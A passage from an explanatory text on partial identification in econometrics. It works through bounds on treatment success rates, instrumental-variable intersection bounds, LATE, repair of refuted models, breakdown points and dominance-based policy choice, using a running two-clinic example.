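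Even such wide intervals ruled out some figures in circulation. By 6 April, deaths from COVID-19 in Italy were 0.027% of the population. Dividing by the highest and lowest possible infection rates, Manski and Molinari found that between 0.1% and 8.6% of infected people had died. The death rate among confirmed cases, 12.5%, was above this range. They assumed that Italy had counted the deaths correctly, but warned that this might not be true.

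A later version of the study used data through 24 April. *Forming COVID-19 Policy Under Uncertainty* (Manski, 2020) gives the new intervals for the infection rate as 0.004 to 0.525 in Illinois, 0.017 to 0.618 in New York and 0.006 to 0.471 in Italy. Nearly three more weeks of testing had raised the lower limits but barely changed the widths of the intervals.

*Estimating population infection rates from non-random testing data* covers US states over roughly the same weeks and gets much narrower intervals by making assumptions about which people get tested. The paper acknowledges that the intervals would be wider if they allowed for uncertainty about the model.

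### Why bounds were slow to catch on

Researchers derived such bounds long before 1990. Manski traces the first well-known case to the econometrician Ragnar Frisch, who in 1934 bounded the slope of a line relating two variables when one of them is measured with error. In 1951 the mathematician Maurice Fréchet studied what the separate distributions of two variables imply about their joint distribution. If 75% of a group would succeed on A and 70% on B, then between 45% and 70% would succeed on both. Two years later the sociologists Otis Dudley Duncan and Beverly Davis used a numerical example to show what totals for an area imply about groups within it. If 70% of a district's adults are farmers and 80% vote, at least 50 of every 70 farmers vote. In 1954 the statisticians William Cochran, Frederick Mosteller and John Tukey proposed that surveys with non-response should allow for the largest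 error that the missing answers could cause.

These early contributions, which Molinari describes as fragmented, did not lead to a general method at the time or change the all-or-nothing view of identification. Some authors also lost faith in their own results, including Cochran, who had decided by 1977 that the largest possible errors were too big for the 1954 proposal to be useful.

People who use research also pressed for point estimates. In *Policy Analysis with Incredible Certitude*, Manski (2011) recalls presenting his first interval results at a conference in 1988, where the econometrician Jerry Hausman objected, "The client needs a point." In Manski's experience, many economic consultants believe policymakers cannot cope with a range. He disagrees, because most ordinary people give sensible answers when researchers ask them for probabilities, and he sees no reason to expect less of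 policymakers.

In *Anatomy of the Selection Problem*, Manski (1988) credits Irving Piliavin with raising the practical question that prompted the work. Researchers who took up the method came to start by working out what they could learn from the data with almost no assumptions, then add assumptions one at a time and report how far each one narrowed the result.

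## Adding assumptions to shrink the set further

In the treatment example, the data are consistent with any success rate from 0.30 to 0.70 for A and from 0.28 to 0.88 for B. Without a new kind of data, the planner can narrow these intervals only by assuming something about a₂ and b₁, the success rates each group would have had on the treatment it did not receive.

### Treating assignment as random

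The most drastic option is to assume that chance alone decided who received which treatment. Suppose the researchers had drawn lots, giving each person a 60% chance of A. In a large population, the people who drew A would on average be neither healthier nor sicker than the people who drew B, so each group would have responded to the other group's treatment just as that group did. Then a₂ = a₁ = 0.50 and b₁ = b₂ = 0.70, which gives

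w(A, s) = 0.30 + 0.40 × 0.50 = 0.50,

w(B, s) = 0.28 + 0.60 × 0.70 = 0.70.

These are the success rates of state s₃ from the earlier list, and both are now point-identified.

Economists often credit this argument to the statistician Ronald Fisher. It holds only for an ideal experiment. Manski (2025), in *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice under Uncertainty*, recalls that many of the economists who analysed income support and job training experiments in the 1970s and 1980s decided the argument was not credible for those programmes.

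In the running example, treatment was not assigned at random, so the same two equalities amount to assuming that the doctors' choices were unrelated to how patients would respond. That assumption would be false if the doctors were good at choosing treatments for their patients.

### Comparing two clinics

Suppose the study covered two clinics of equal size. The first gave A to 90% of its patients and the second to 30%, which averages to the 60% in the data. At both clinics, treatment succeeded for half of the patients on A and 70% of those on B. The planner knows nothing about how the doctors chose treatments, but believes that the two clinics serve similar patients, so that giving everyone A would produce the same success rate at either clinic, and likewise for B.

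Applying the same calculation as before to each clinic's records gives an interval for each treatment's success rate there. At the first clinic, 0.90 × 0.50 = 0.45 of the patients received A and succeeded, and the 10% who received B could all have failed or all have succeeded if they had received A.

| Clinic | Share on A | Interval for A | Interval for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 90% | 0.45 to 0.55 | 0.07 to 0.97 |
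| Second | 30% | 0.15 to 0.85 | 0.49 to 0.79 |
| Both | 60% | 0.45 to 0.55 | 0.49 to 0.79 |

If the clinics share one success rate for A, that rate must lie in both intervals for A, and likewise for B. The last row therefore contains only the overlaps. Econometricians call a variable such as the clinic an instrumental variable, or instrument, and the overlap an intersection bound. The first clinic's data are more informative about A and the second's about B, because each clinic gave most of its patients that treatment.

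When several intervals bound the same quantity, the narrowest does not always do the most to shrink their overlap. In Manski's example, the records of three clinicians put the same survival rate between 0.4 and 0.7, between 0.2 and 0.6, and between 0.5 and 1. The intervals overlap from 0.5 to 0.6, and the overlap would be the same without the first interval, the narrowest of the three.

Combining the two clinics' data rules out the welfare values of both s₁ and s₂ from the earlier list, since A's success rate was 0.60 in one of those states and 0.40 in the other. But this depends on the planner's assumption that the patients at the two clinics are similar, which could be false without the records showing it. If the true success rates for A were 0.46 at the first clinic and 0.80 at the second, each would fit its own clinic's interval, but the average over all patients would be 0.63, above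 the planner's upper limit of 0.55.

### Capping the difference between the groups

A planner may think that the doctors' choices were not random but also not very well informed. One way to express this is a cap, r, on how far the people who received a treatment and the people who did not could differ in their average response to it. Then a₂ lies within r of 0.50 and b₁ within r of 0.70, so

w(A, s) lies in 0.50 ± 0.40r,

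w(B, s) lies in 0.70 ± 0.60r.

The formulas hold for r up to 0.3. Beyond that, the formula for B's upper end would require b₁ to exceed 1, so the upper end stays at 0.88. A cap of zero gives the same answer as random assignment. With a cap of 0.1, A lies between 0.46 and 0.54 and B between 0.64 and 0.76. The state s₁ remains possible only if the cap is at least one third, and s₂ only if it is at least 0.25. A planner can repeat the calculation for several caps to see when the decision changes, which in this example happens as r passes 0.2.

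Election polls show why such a cap can be useful. Dominitz and Manski (2025) note in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* that response rates in recent American polls are commonly below 2%. If 2% of voters respond and 52% of them favour a candidate, the poll alone puts the candidate's support among all voters between about 1% and 99%. If the planner assumes that support among nonrespondents is within five percentage points of support among respondents, the interval becomes 47.1% to 56.9%. Nearly all of the information in that interval comes from the cap, so it's worth asking what the five-point figure is based on.

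### What stronger assumptions cost

The table gives the intervals for each of the assumptions so far.

| Assumption | Success rate of A | Success rate of B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 to 0.70 | 0.28 to 0.88 |
| Cap of 0.3 | 0.38 to 0.62 | 0.52 to 0.88 |
| Similar patients at both clinics | 0.45 to 0.55 | 0.49 to 0.79 |
| Cap of 0.1 | 0.46 to 0.54 | 0.64 to 0.76 |
| Random assignment | 0.50 | 0.70 |

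In 2003 Manski named the "Law of Decreasing Credibility": "the credibility of inference decreases with the strength of ..." If one assumption implies another, the first can't reasonably be more believable than the second. Anyone who accepts a cap of 0.1 must also accept a cap of 0.3, so the wider interval under the 0.3 cap is at least as credible.

The law ranks two assumptions only when one implies the other. A planner who knows that patients go to whichever clinic is nearer might trust the comparison of clinics more than a cap of 0.3, even though the comparison gives a narrower interval for A. The law also doesn't measure how credible any assumption is. Manski admits that credibility is hard to define, and notes that the *Oxford English Dictionary* defines "credible" as "believable" and "believable" as "credible". The law is most useful as a warning to a researcher with a narrow interval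 to check which assumptions it depends on.

The statistician Donald Rubin proposed in 1977 that researchers assign probabilities to the possible differences between people who answer a survey and people who don't. Dominitz and Manski object that researchers seldom have a credible basis for these probabilities. But a planner who does have one, for instance from a survey that later tracked down the people who had refused, would lose information by keeping only the ends of the range.

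### Picking the simplest state

Researchers who have no credible assumption to add sometimes choose the simplest of the surviving states. They often cite Occam's razor, the medieval maxim that one should not assume more than is necessary. The economist Milton Friedman wrote in 1953 that a choice among hypotheses that fit the evidence equally well must be partly arbitrary, but that simplicity is a relevant consideration. The philosopher Richard Swinburne went further, arguing that simplicity is itself evidence of truth.

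In 2026 Manski criticised this practice on several grounds. The word "simplicity" is vague, and he knows of no serious foundation for believing that simpler hypotheses are more likely to be true. Friedman never explained why a scientist should choose one hypothesis at all instead of reporting what each plausible one predicts. Nobody has shown that choosing by simplicity leads to good decisions.

The running example illustrates the vagueness. "The doctors chose at random" is a simple hypothesis, and it implies that B would succeed for 70% of the population. "The doctors gave every patient the treatment that was better for that patient" is about as simple. It implies that no patient who failed would have succeeded on the other treatment, so neither treatment could succeed for more than 58% of the population, the success rate in the study. Both hypotheses fit the data exactly, but the success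 rates they imply for B differ by at least 12 percentage points.

*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) gives a version of a more careful argument for simplicity from Bayesian statistics, in which researchers assign probabilities to hypotheses and update them with data. A flexible model can fit many possible data sets, so it spreads its probability thinly over them. A simpler model makes a narrower range of predictions, and if the data fall within that range, it gives them a higher probability. The data then favour the simpler model, even if the flexible one fits slightly better. *It's all in your head* (2026), which reviews the history of this idea, describes how statisticians split the comparison of two models into a term for how well each fits and an "Occam factor".

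This argument applies when the models predict different data, but the surviving states all imply the same distribution. Compare a model in which the two groups respond alike, which has three free numbers (p, a₁ and b₂), with a model that leaves all five free. If the researcher assigns the same prior probabilities to the three numbers in both models, and a₂ and b₁ vary independently of them in the second, then both models give the same probability to any data the study could produce. The Occam factor is therefore 1, and no amount of data will favour the simpler model. A preference for it can come only from the researcher's prior probabilities, so it is one more assumption whose credibility the planner has to judge. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* also acknowledges that an equation can be simple in one coordinate system and complicated in another. *It's all in your head* warns that the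 razor can be a dangerous tool when applied to living bodies, which are what treatments act on.

Philosophers of science call the same problem underdetermination, meaning that the evidence does not settle which of several theories is true. John Stuart Mill observed in the nineteenth century that two conflicting hypotheses may both account for all the known phenomena. The philosopher Philip Kitcher dismissed underdetermination as a "philosopher's problem", while Margaret Turnbull replied that scientists often face a practical form of it, in which current evidence does not favour one theory over its rivals. Manski regards this practical form as especially close to partial identification. He adds that philosophers have usually assumed that a scientist must accept or reject each hypothesis. A planner can instead choose an action while several hypotheses remain open.

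### Effects for part of the population

Some economists avoid a wide interval by asking a narrower question whose answer the data determine exactly. In the first pair of clinics, suppose that the two clinics' patients are alike in every respect, including how doctors at each clinic would treat them, and that nobody who would receive B at the first clinic would receive A at the second. Then 30% of patients would receive A at either clinic, 10% would receive B at either, and the remaining 60% would receive A at the first and B at the second. Economists call this last group compliers, because their treatment follows the instrument, and call the average effect on them the local average treatment effect, or LATE.

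At the first clinic, 45% of the patients succeeded on A and 7% on B, a total of 52%. At the second, 15% succeeded on A and 49% on B, a total of 64%. Since only the compliers' treatment depends on the clinic, they account for the whole 12-point gap. They are 60% of the patients, so B must raise their success rate by 0.12 / 0.60, or 20 percentage points. The calculation needs no assumption about how the other 40% would respond to the treatment they didn't get.

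Manski argues that such effects have no policy relevance. A planner who must choose one treatment for everyone must also consider the 30% who would have received A anywhere, and there are no data on how they would do on B. On average, they could do anywhere from 50 points worse to 50 points better on B than on A. Including them and the 10% who would always receive B, the advantage of B over A in the whole population could be anything from −6 to 34 points. Manski says that researchers who report only the 20 points "sacrifice relevance for certitude", and compares them to the drunk who looks for his keys under the lamppost because the light is better there.

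Heckman (2023), in lecture slides on LATE, adds that different instruments identify different effects. Comparing two clinics that gave A to 80% and 50% of their patients would give the effect on a different group, 30% of the population, and that effect might be quite different. The economist and blogger Marc Bellemare (2012), in *never too late part 2*, quotes a paper that compared the effect on compliers with the effect on the whole population in two published political science experiments. The paper found that the two effects can differ considerably.

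The best-known defence is Guido Imbens's *Better LATE Than Nothing* (2009), a reply to criticisms by Angus Deaton and by Heckman and Sergio Urzua. Imbens, who had introduced LATE with Joshua Angrist in 1994, argued that economists had made their work more credible by getting valid estimates for the people they studied and by being clearer about who those people were. Angrist and Jörn-Steffen Pischke (2010) called the wider movement a "credibility revolution", contrasting it with structural models, which predict a policy's effects on everyone but often need very strong assumptions to do so. On this view, a sound estimate for part of the population is at least as relevant as an estimate for all of it that depends on assumptions nobody believes.

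Sometimes the effect on the narrow group is the one that matters for the decision. Angrist's 1990 study of the Vietnam draft lottery estimated how military service affected the earnings of the men who were drafted, because the policy question was whether veterans had been adequately compensated. Similarly, a manager considering whether to make the first clinic follow the second clinic's practice would want the effect on compliers, since only their treatment would change. The switch would raise success at the first clinic by 12 points.

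In the clinic example, both sides would agree that, if the assumptions hold, the effect is 20 points for compliers and between −6 and 34 points for everyone. Manski allows that a study of one group has some relevance to a larger population if the group's share of that population is known. His complaint is strongest against researchers who report only the effect on compliers when their readers have to decide for everyone, and a researcher can answer it by reporting the range as well.

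### When no state survives

Assumptions can also rule out every state. Suppose two other clinics, again of equal size, each gave A to 90% of their patients. Half of those patients succeeded at the first clinic, and 80% did at the second. The success rate of A is then between 0.45 and 0.55 at the first clinic and between 0.72 and 0.82 at the second. These intervals don't overlap, so if the planner assumes that the clinics have the same success rate for A, the identified set is empty and at least one of the planner's assumptions must be false.

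The records do not show which assumption is false. The second clinic's patients may have been healthier, or its staff may have been better at giving treatment A, so that A was not the same treatment in both clinics. This is an example of the Duhem–Quine thesis, which holds that evidence contradicts a group of assumptions together, and that one can always keep any of them by giving up another.

A nearly empty set is also suspect, like the spuriously tight one in the earnings example. If 61% of the second clinic's patients on A had succeeded, the two clinics' data together would have bounded A's success rate between 0.549 and 0.550. *Information Based Inference in Models with Set-Valued Predictions and Misspecification* (2024) warns that readers may mistake such tight bounds for a sign of highly informative data.

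*Discordant Relaxations of Misspecified Models* (Kédagni, Li and Mourifié, 2020) shows that a researcher can also miss the contradiction. To simplify a calculation, researchers often use weighted averages of the bounds instead of the bounds themselves. If A had the same success rate at both clinics, every averaged interval would contain it. With weights of 5/9 on the second clinic and 4/9 on the first, the averaged interval is 0.60 to 0.70. With 5/27 on the second clinic, it is 0.50 to 0.60. A researcher who used both averages would conclude that A's success rate is exactly 0.60. Another researcher, who replaced the second average with one that puts 25/27 on the second clinic, would get 0.70 to 0.80 and conclude that the rate is exactly 0.70. Neither would see any sign that the clinics' bounds conflict. Researchers can avoid this mistake by checking that all the bounds overlap before trusting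 a narrow answer from some of them.

### Repairing assumptions that the data refute

Researchers often report a refuted model's estimate anyway, arguing that a large enough sample will refute any model. Masten and Poirier (2018), in *Salvaging Falsified Instrumental Variable Models*, answer that no data can refute a model whose assumptions are weak enough. They also cite a 1989 study by Heckman and Joseph Hotz, in which estimates from models that failed checks against the data were much further from experimental results than estimates from models that passed.

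Masten and Poirier propose relaxing the assumptions gradually until some state survives. In the clinic case, the planner could let the two clinics' success rates for A differ by up to some gap. The smallest gap that fits the records is 0.72 − 0.55 = 0.17. With that gap, the first clinic's rate must be 0.55 and the second's 0.72, so the average for all the patients is exactly 0.635. (Masten and Poirier use a different scale, based on how far a patient's response to A may be related to which clinic the patient attends. On that scale, the smallest relaxation here is about 0.12.)

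When several assumptions are in doubt, relaxing one further may let the researcher relax another less. Masten and Poirier define the falsification frontier as the set of smallest relaxations that make the assumptions consistent with the data. They recommend that researchers report the falsification adaptive set, which contains every value of the quantity of interest that is possible at some point on that frontier.

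Refuting the assumption has led to an exact answer for A, but Masten and Poirier acknowledge that their set is optimistic, because it supposes that the assumptions are false by no more than the data require. They advise researchers to report larger relaxations as well. If the clinics' rates may differ by up to 0.22, the average lies between 0.61 and 0.66. Once the permitted gap reaches 0.27, the interval is 0.585 to 0.685, the same as if the planner had pooled the records and assumed nothing about the clinics.

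The repaired answer can be far from the original one. Masten and Poirier estimated how strongly price affects demand for breakfast cereals in 53 American cities, using data for 2012 to 2016. In one version of their model, the refuted assumptions gave a price coefficient of −16.23, where a more negative number means that buyers are more sensitive to price. The falsification adaptive set ran from −58.96 to −17.97, so it did not contain the original estimate. Other researchers have since used the method, including in *The Markup falsification Adaptative Set* (2026), which applies it to estimates of how far firms' prices exceed their costs.

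Kédagni and his co-authors prefer to drop whole assumptions. A planner with a new population to treat might assume that it resembles one of the two clinics but not the other. Either assumption fits the records, and the two are equally modest, so the planner should keep the values that either allows. A's success rate is then between 0.45 and 0.55 or between 0.72 and 0.82, which rules out 0.635. *Robust Identification in Randomized Experiments with Noncompliance* (2024) also drops whole assumptions, and finds the results easier to interpret than those of gradual relaxation. The choice between dropping assumptions and relaxing them gradually depends on what the planner thinks went wrong, since the records are compatible with both.

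Hounyo (2026), in *Inference After Model Refutation*, asks researchers to list the possible repairs to a refuted model and rank them by how much each gives up, before seeing the data. Researchers then report every value allowed by any of the repairs that give up the least among those that could fit. Hounyo applied this to a study of how national institutions affect income in 140 countries, which used two instruments based on language. The data refuted the assumption that both instruments were valid. Dropping each instrument in turn gave two intervals that barely overlapped, and the usual estimate, which relies on both instruments, excluded part of each interval. The lower end of the effect was about 0.75 whichever instrument Hounyo dropped, but the upper end moved by about one unit. The data therefore supported a positive effect but left its size uncertain.

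## Checking whether the surviving states agree on the best action

A planner who has worked out the identified set S(Q) can check whether one action is best in every state it contains. If so, the planner can take that action and lose nothing by not knowing which state is true.

### One surviving state

After learning Q, the planner applies the three criteria to S(Q) instead of S. For subjective expected welfare, this also means rescaling the probabilities of the surviving states so that they add up to 1. Manski shows that if S(Q) contains only the state s, all three criteria become the same problem,

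max over c ∈ C of w(c, s).

With subjective expected welfare, s has probability 1, so the average welfare of an action is simply w(c, s). With maximin, the lowest welfare over a single state is also w(c, s). With minimax regret, the largest regret of c over a single state is

[max over d ∈ C of w(d, s)] − w(c, s).

The term in brackets is the same for every c, so regret is smallest where w(c, s) is largest, and there it is zero.

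If we assume random assignment in the treatment example, the success rates are 0.50 for A and 0.70 for B. B is then the best choice under all three criteria, and no planner choosing between the two treatments could achieve a success rate above 0.70, however much more data they had.

The result also doesn't depend on the planner's welfare scale. *Inequality Sensitive Optimal Treatment Assignment* (2024) measures welfare by the outcome that, if everyone had it, would be as good as the actual unequal distribution of outcomes. The three criteria again agree when the state is point-identified. Any other measure that ranks the distributions in the same order would lead to the same choice, because only the order matters in a single state.

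When several states survive, the best action can depend on the scale used to measure outcomes. Suppose two states are equally probable, one action yields 0.50 in both, and another yields 0.20 in one and 0.70 in the other. The first action has the higher average, 0.50 against 0.45. If the planner squares every number, the averages become 0.25 and 0.265, so the second action has the higher average.

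### Planning before the distribution is known

A planner may have to commit to a plan before seeing the study's results. The plan assigns an action to every distribution the study could reveal. If the state is uniformly point-identified, each of these distributions is consistent with only one state, so we can write the plan as a function c(s) of the state.

Let c*(s) be a best action in state s, chosen in this way for every s. Then for any other plan c and every state s,

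w(c*(s), s) ≥ w(c(s), s).

Because the inequality holds in every state, it also holds for the minimum over states and for the average over states, whatever probabilities the planner uses. c* has zero regret in every state, and regret can't be negative. So c* is a solution under all three criteria.

For example, if the planner's list contains only s₃ and s₄, the plan is to give B if the study reveals Q and A if it reveals Q′. This yields 0.70 in s₃ and 0.60 in s₄, the highest value possible in each state.

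Under maximin, c* may not be the only solution. Suppose the best attainable welfare is 0.50 in one state and 0.90 in another. A plan that yields 0.50 and 0.60 has the same minimum as c*, so maximin ranks the two equally, even though the plan yields 0.30 less than c* in the second state. A planner who also refuses dominated plans would reject it.

### Two states that disagree

Suppose that S(Q) contains two states, s and t, and that no action is best in both. Any action the planner takes is then less than the best in at least one of them, and that state may be the true one. The planner can't use Q to tell the states apart, because both imply it. A plan made in advance doesn't help either, because it assigns a single action to Q and so takes the same action in both states. No rule based on Q can therefore guarantee maximum welfare, and Manski calls maximisation in this case "logically impossible".

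In the treatment example, s₁ and s₂ are two such states. Choosing A loses 0.30 if s₂ is true, and choosing B loses 0.10 if s₁ is true. The planner might happen to choose the better treatment but could not know it. If the planner randomizes, choosing B with probability δ, the expected loss is 0.10δ in s₁ and 0.30(1 − δ) in s₂, and no δ makes both zero.

The proof needs two surviving states that have no best action in common. The states s₂ and s₃ both imply Q and differ in the success rate of A, but B is best in each. If only these two survived, the planner could maximise welfare by choosing B without knowing which was the true state.

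### The sign of the welfare contrast

With two actions, the planner only needs to know which has the higher welfare. The welfare contrast is the welfare of one minus that of the other, and in *Local Asymptotics for Treatment Choice with Partial Identification* (2026) the best action depends only on its sign. In the treatment example, subtracting the two welfare equations gives

w(B, s) − w(A, s) = 0.60 · b₁ − 0.40 · a₂ − 0.02.

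The table shows the possible values of this contrast under the assumptions from the previous section, and under the new assumption that the patients who received B were sicker, in the sense that on either treatment they would have succeeded no more often than the patients who received A. Under this new assumption, a₂ is at most 0.50 and b₁ is at least 0.70.

| Assumption | Advantage of B over A | Better treatment |
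|---|---|---|
| None | −0.42 to 0.58 | Unknown |
| Cap of 0.3 | −0.10 to 0.50 | Unknown |
| Similar patients at both clinics | −0.06 to 0.34 | Unknown |
| Cap of 0.2 | 0 to 0.40 | B |
| Sicker patients received B | 0.20 to 0.58 | B |
| Cap of 0.1 | 0.10 to 0.30 | B |
| Random assignment | 0.20 | B |

With a cap of 0.1, the planner knows neither success rate exactly but should choose B, because B is better in every surviving state. Treating the assignment as random would lead to the same choice but would require a much stronger assumption.

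The width of the interval is a poor guide to whether the choice is settled. The comparison of clinics and the cap of 0.2 both leave an interval 0.40 wide, but only the cap rules out the states in which A is better. The assumption about sicker patients settles the choice even though it does not specify how much sicker they were.

To know which action is better, a planner also needs the whole range of possible effects to be on one side of zero. Rejecting the hypothesis of no effect only requires that the range exclude zero, as Heckman (1999) points out in *Causal Parameters and Policy Analysis in Economics*, so a researcher can do it without knowing the effect exactly. For Utah's juvenile offenders with two or more referrals, Manski and Nagin's strongest assumptions implied that residential treatment raises reoffending under one account of how judges decide and lowers it under the other. A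 planner who thinks either account may be true knows that the sentence affects reoffending, but not which sentence is better.

### How much selection would change the choice

The table shows that the choice between A and B is settled at a cap of 0.2 and open at a cap of 0.3. To find where it changes, consider the surviving state that is worst for B. In that state, the people who received B would have done better on A than the A group did, by the full amount r, and the people who received A would have done worse on B than the B group did, again by r. Then a₂ = 0.50 + r and b₁ = 0.70 − r, and the contrast is

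0.60 · (0.70 − r) − 0.40 · (0.50 + r) − 0.02 = 0.20 − r.

If r is less than 0.2, B is better in every surviving state. At exactly 0.2, the treatments tie in the worst state and B is better in all the others. Above 0.2, A is better in some surviving states. With r = 0.25, for instance, A could succeed for 60% of the population and B for 55%.

Econometricians call 0.2 the breakdown point of the conclusion that B is better, meaning the furthest the planner can relax the assumption before the conclusion no longer follows. The planner still has to judge, from knowledge of the patients and doctors, whether the groups are likely to differ by more than 20 points, but this may be easier than settling on one value of r.

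The breakdown point here equals the raw difference between the success rates, 0.70 − 0.50. With a cap of r on both groups, the worst contrast is always the raw difference minus r, whatever share of people received each treatment, as long as the unseen rates stay between 0 and 1. Selection can therefore reverse the choice only if it can account for the whole raw difference.

Across all the juveniles in the Utah records, reoffending was 18 percentage points higher after residential treatment, so by the same arithmetic nonresidential sentences would remain the better choice up to a cap of 0.18. Among juveniles with two or more referrals, the raw difference was 0.02, so the conclusion would hold only up to a cap of 0.02.

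Costs also change the breakdown point. Yata (2021), in *Optimal Decision Rules Under Partial Identification*, notes that a planner can include a policy's cost by subtracting it from the outcome. If B's extra cost is worth 15 points of success, B has to beat A by 15 points. The contrast then lies within r of 0.05, so with the same evidence, the choice of B breaks down at a cap of 0.05 instead of 0.2.

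The planner may trust one half of the assumption more than the other. Let r_A be the cap on how far a₂ may be from 0.50, and r_B the cap on how far b₁ may be from 0.70. B is then best in every surviving state as long as

0.40 · r_A + 0.60 · r_B ≤ 0.20.

Pairs of caps that make the two sides equal form a breakdown frontier, the term Masten and Poirier (2017) use in *Inference on Breakdown Frontiers* for the boundary between assumptions that imply a conclusion and assumptions that do not. One end is at r_A = 0.50 and r_B = 0, so if b₁ is exactly 0.70, no possible value of a₂ would make A better, since a₂ cannot exceed 1. The other end is at r_A = 0 and r_B = 1/3, so a large enough error about b₁ could reverse the choice on its own. A planner worried about the choice of B should therefore think hardest about how the people who received A would have done on B.

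Joel Horowitz and Manski worked with breakdown points in 1995, and Patrick Kline and Andres Santos later proposed methods for judging the sampling error in one. That error matters in practice because the breakdown point is estimated from the raw success rates in a sample.

### When the intervals overlap

Planners often have a separate interval for the welfare of each action. Even if the intervals overlap, the same action may be best in every surviving state, depending on which pairs of welfare values can occur together.

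Suppose A's welfare lies between L_A and U_A, B's lies between L_B and U_B, and every pair of values in these ranges belongs to some surviving state. Manski's condition for neither treatment to dominate is that U_B > L_A and U_A > L_B. Under this condition, A is better in the state that combines its highest value with B's lowest, and B is better in the state that combines its highest value with A's lowest. In the comparison of clinics, A's highest value is 0.55 and B's lowest is 0.49, so the planner cannot rule out a state in which A is better.

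If an assumption links the two values, overlapping intervals don't show that the best action differs across the surviving states. Suppose the planner must treat a different population, and knows only that A would succeed for between 40% and 60% of it, depending on how ill its patients are. Randomised trials in many places have found that B's success rate is always 10 points higher than A's, however ill the patients are, and the planner has good reason to expect the same here. B's success rate then lies between 50% and 70%. The intervals overlap from 50% to 60%, but B is better by 10 points in every surviving state. The contrast between the success rates is point-identified, although neither rate is.

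If the planner had subtracted the ends of the separate intervals, the contrast would have seemed to lie between −0.10 and 0.30. That range is an outer region, since its lower end pairs a healthy population on A with a sick one on B. A planner who relied on it would wrongly conclude that the surviving states disagree on the best action. The planner should instead bound the contrast directly, as Balke and Pearl did.

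If the intervals do not overlap, the action with the higher interval is better in every surviving state, whether or not the values are linked.

### Marschak's maxim

Jacob Marschak argued in 1953 that different decisions require different amounts of knowledge about the economy. Heckman (2010), in *Building Bridges Between Structural and Program Evaluation Approaches to Evaluating Policy*, named this idea Marschak's maxim. Under this maxim, a researcher starts with a well-defined decision and works out what they need to know to make it. Often this is some combination of a model's parameters that is easier to identify than the parameters themselves.

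Marschak's main example was a tax on a previously untaxed good. To forecast the price and sales under the tax, a planner needs both the supply schedule and the demand schedule. But as Heckman explains, predicting how a price change from outside the market would affect consumers requires only the demand schedule. In Koopmans's market with rainfall records, the data determine demand but not supply, so the planner could predict the effect of such a price change on consumers but not the price and sales under the tax.

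Some decisions require only the ratio of two effects. In Koopmans's market with two years' incomes, a planner might want a fixed payment to households to raise this year's sales as much as possible. The data determine the ratio of the two income effects, and that ratio is enough to show that the payment should come this year.

*Personalized Subsidy Rules* (2022) studies subsidies that encourage people to take up a treatment. To predict the effect of any subsidy, a planner would need to know how the treatment's benefit differs between people who take it up readily and people who need a lot of persuading. If the planner is considering only subsidy levels that already occur in the data, the data identify the best rule without that knowledge, for much the same reason as in Koopmans's point about forecasts.

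Learning only enough to settle one decision may leave the next one unsettled. Knowing that B beats A by somewhere between 10 and 30 points is enough to choose B if the treatments cost the same, but not if B's extra cost is worth 15 points. A full model, if the planner could identify one, would answer both questions. Heckman accepts that this approach covers fewer policies than a full model, but values it because it needs weaker assumptions and its results are easier for other researchers to check.

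The maxim also differs from the practice Manski criticised in the debate over local average treatment effects. A researcher who reports only the effect on compliers may have chosen it because the data identify it. Marschak started from the decision, so the narrower quantity must be enough to settle that decision.

### Ranking more than two policies

Kasy (2016), in *Partial Identification, Distributional Preferences, and the Welfare Ranking of Policies*, applies the same test to every pair of policies. The data rank two policies only if the sign of their welfare difference is the same in every surviving state. This gives a partial ranking, so the planner can order some pairs but not others. Kasy notes that other authors call this ranking "dominance".

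Kasy's application is Project STAR, a Tennessee experiment that randomly assigned pupils to small or large classes. Some pupils assigned to large classes moved to small ones, so the experiment only partially identified the effects of class size. Assuming only random assignment, Kasy could not rank the policies. He could rank some of them after also assuming the directions in which assignment affects class size and class size affects scores. Smaller classes for everyone raised scores, including those of the best pupils. Moving teachers towards pupils on free lunches, a sign of poverty, raised the scores of the weakest pupils, but its effect on the highest scores remained undetermined.

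An invented example shows why moving resources is harder to judge than adding them. Suppose half the pupils are poor, and small classes would raise poor pupils' scores by 2 to 8 points and other pupils' scores by 1 to 5. Small classes for everyone would raise the average score by 1.5 to 6.5 points. But if the school can afford small classes for only one half, the average could be anywhere from 1.5 points lower to 3.5 points higher if the poor pupils get them than if the others do.

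Kasy shows that with a fixed budget, we cannot rank any of the affordable policies from the data if the surviving states include one in which the effects are proportional to the costs, along with the states close to it. In that state a dollar does the same good wherever the school spends it, and in the states close to it either of two policies can be better. Here small classes cost the same for both halves, and an effect of 3 points for each is well within the bounds. If the bounds on the gain for poor pupils had been 6 and 8 points, the effects would not have been equal in any surviving state, and the school should have given the small classes to the poor pupils.

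The number of pairs to compare grows quickly with the number of actions. *Optimal Dynamic Treatment Regimes and Partial Welfare Ordering* (2019) studies regimes in which the second treatment can depend on how a patient responded to the first. With two treatments at each stage, a regime specifies the first treatment, the second after a success and the second after a failure, so there are eight regimes and 28 pairs. The paper bounds each pair's welfare gap separately and combines the signs into a partial ranking. It also lists the complete rankings that fit the partial one, any of which could be true.

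### Making the check

The planner should start by bounding the contrast between each pair of actions directly, not from separate intervals for each action. Suppose a randomised trial in the same population has shown that a third treatment, C, succeeds for 55% of people. For A and B, the planner relies on the comparison of clinics, so A succeeds for between 45% and 55% of people and B for between 49% and 79%. The advantage of C over A then lies between 0 and 0.10, that of B over A between −0.06 and 0.34, and that of B over C between −0.06 and 0.24.

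The planner next drops every dominated action. C is at least as good as A in every surviving state and better in all but those where A succeeds for 55%, so the planner drops A. The order in which the planner drops actions does not matter, because if one action dominates a second and the second dominates a third, the first also dominates the third.

If only one action is left, the planner should take it, because it is best in every surviving state. If several are left and they have the same welfare in every surviving state, the planner can take any of them. Otherwise the best action differs across the surviving states, since an action that was best in all of them would have eliminated the rest. Here B and C are left. C is better if B succeeds for less than 55% of people, and B is better if it succeeds for more. The planner faces ambiguity, but only about these two treatments.

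An action that is best in none of the surviving states may still be the right choice, so the list should not be shortened further by dropping all such actions. Suppose one action yields 0.90 in one state and 0.10 in another, a second yields the reverse, and a third yields 0.50 in both. The third is never the best, but neither of the others dominates it, and it is the maximin choice.

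## Choosing one action when the surviving states disagree

The link between identification and this kind of choice is fairly recent. Manski (2000), in *Identification problems and decisions under ambiguity*, pointed out that a planner who knows the distribution of the data, but not which surviving state is true, faces what the economist Daniel Ellsberg had called ambiguity.

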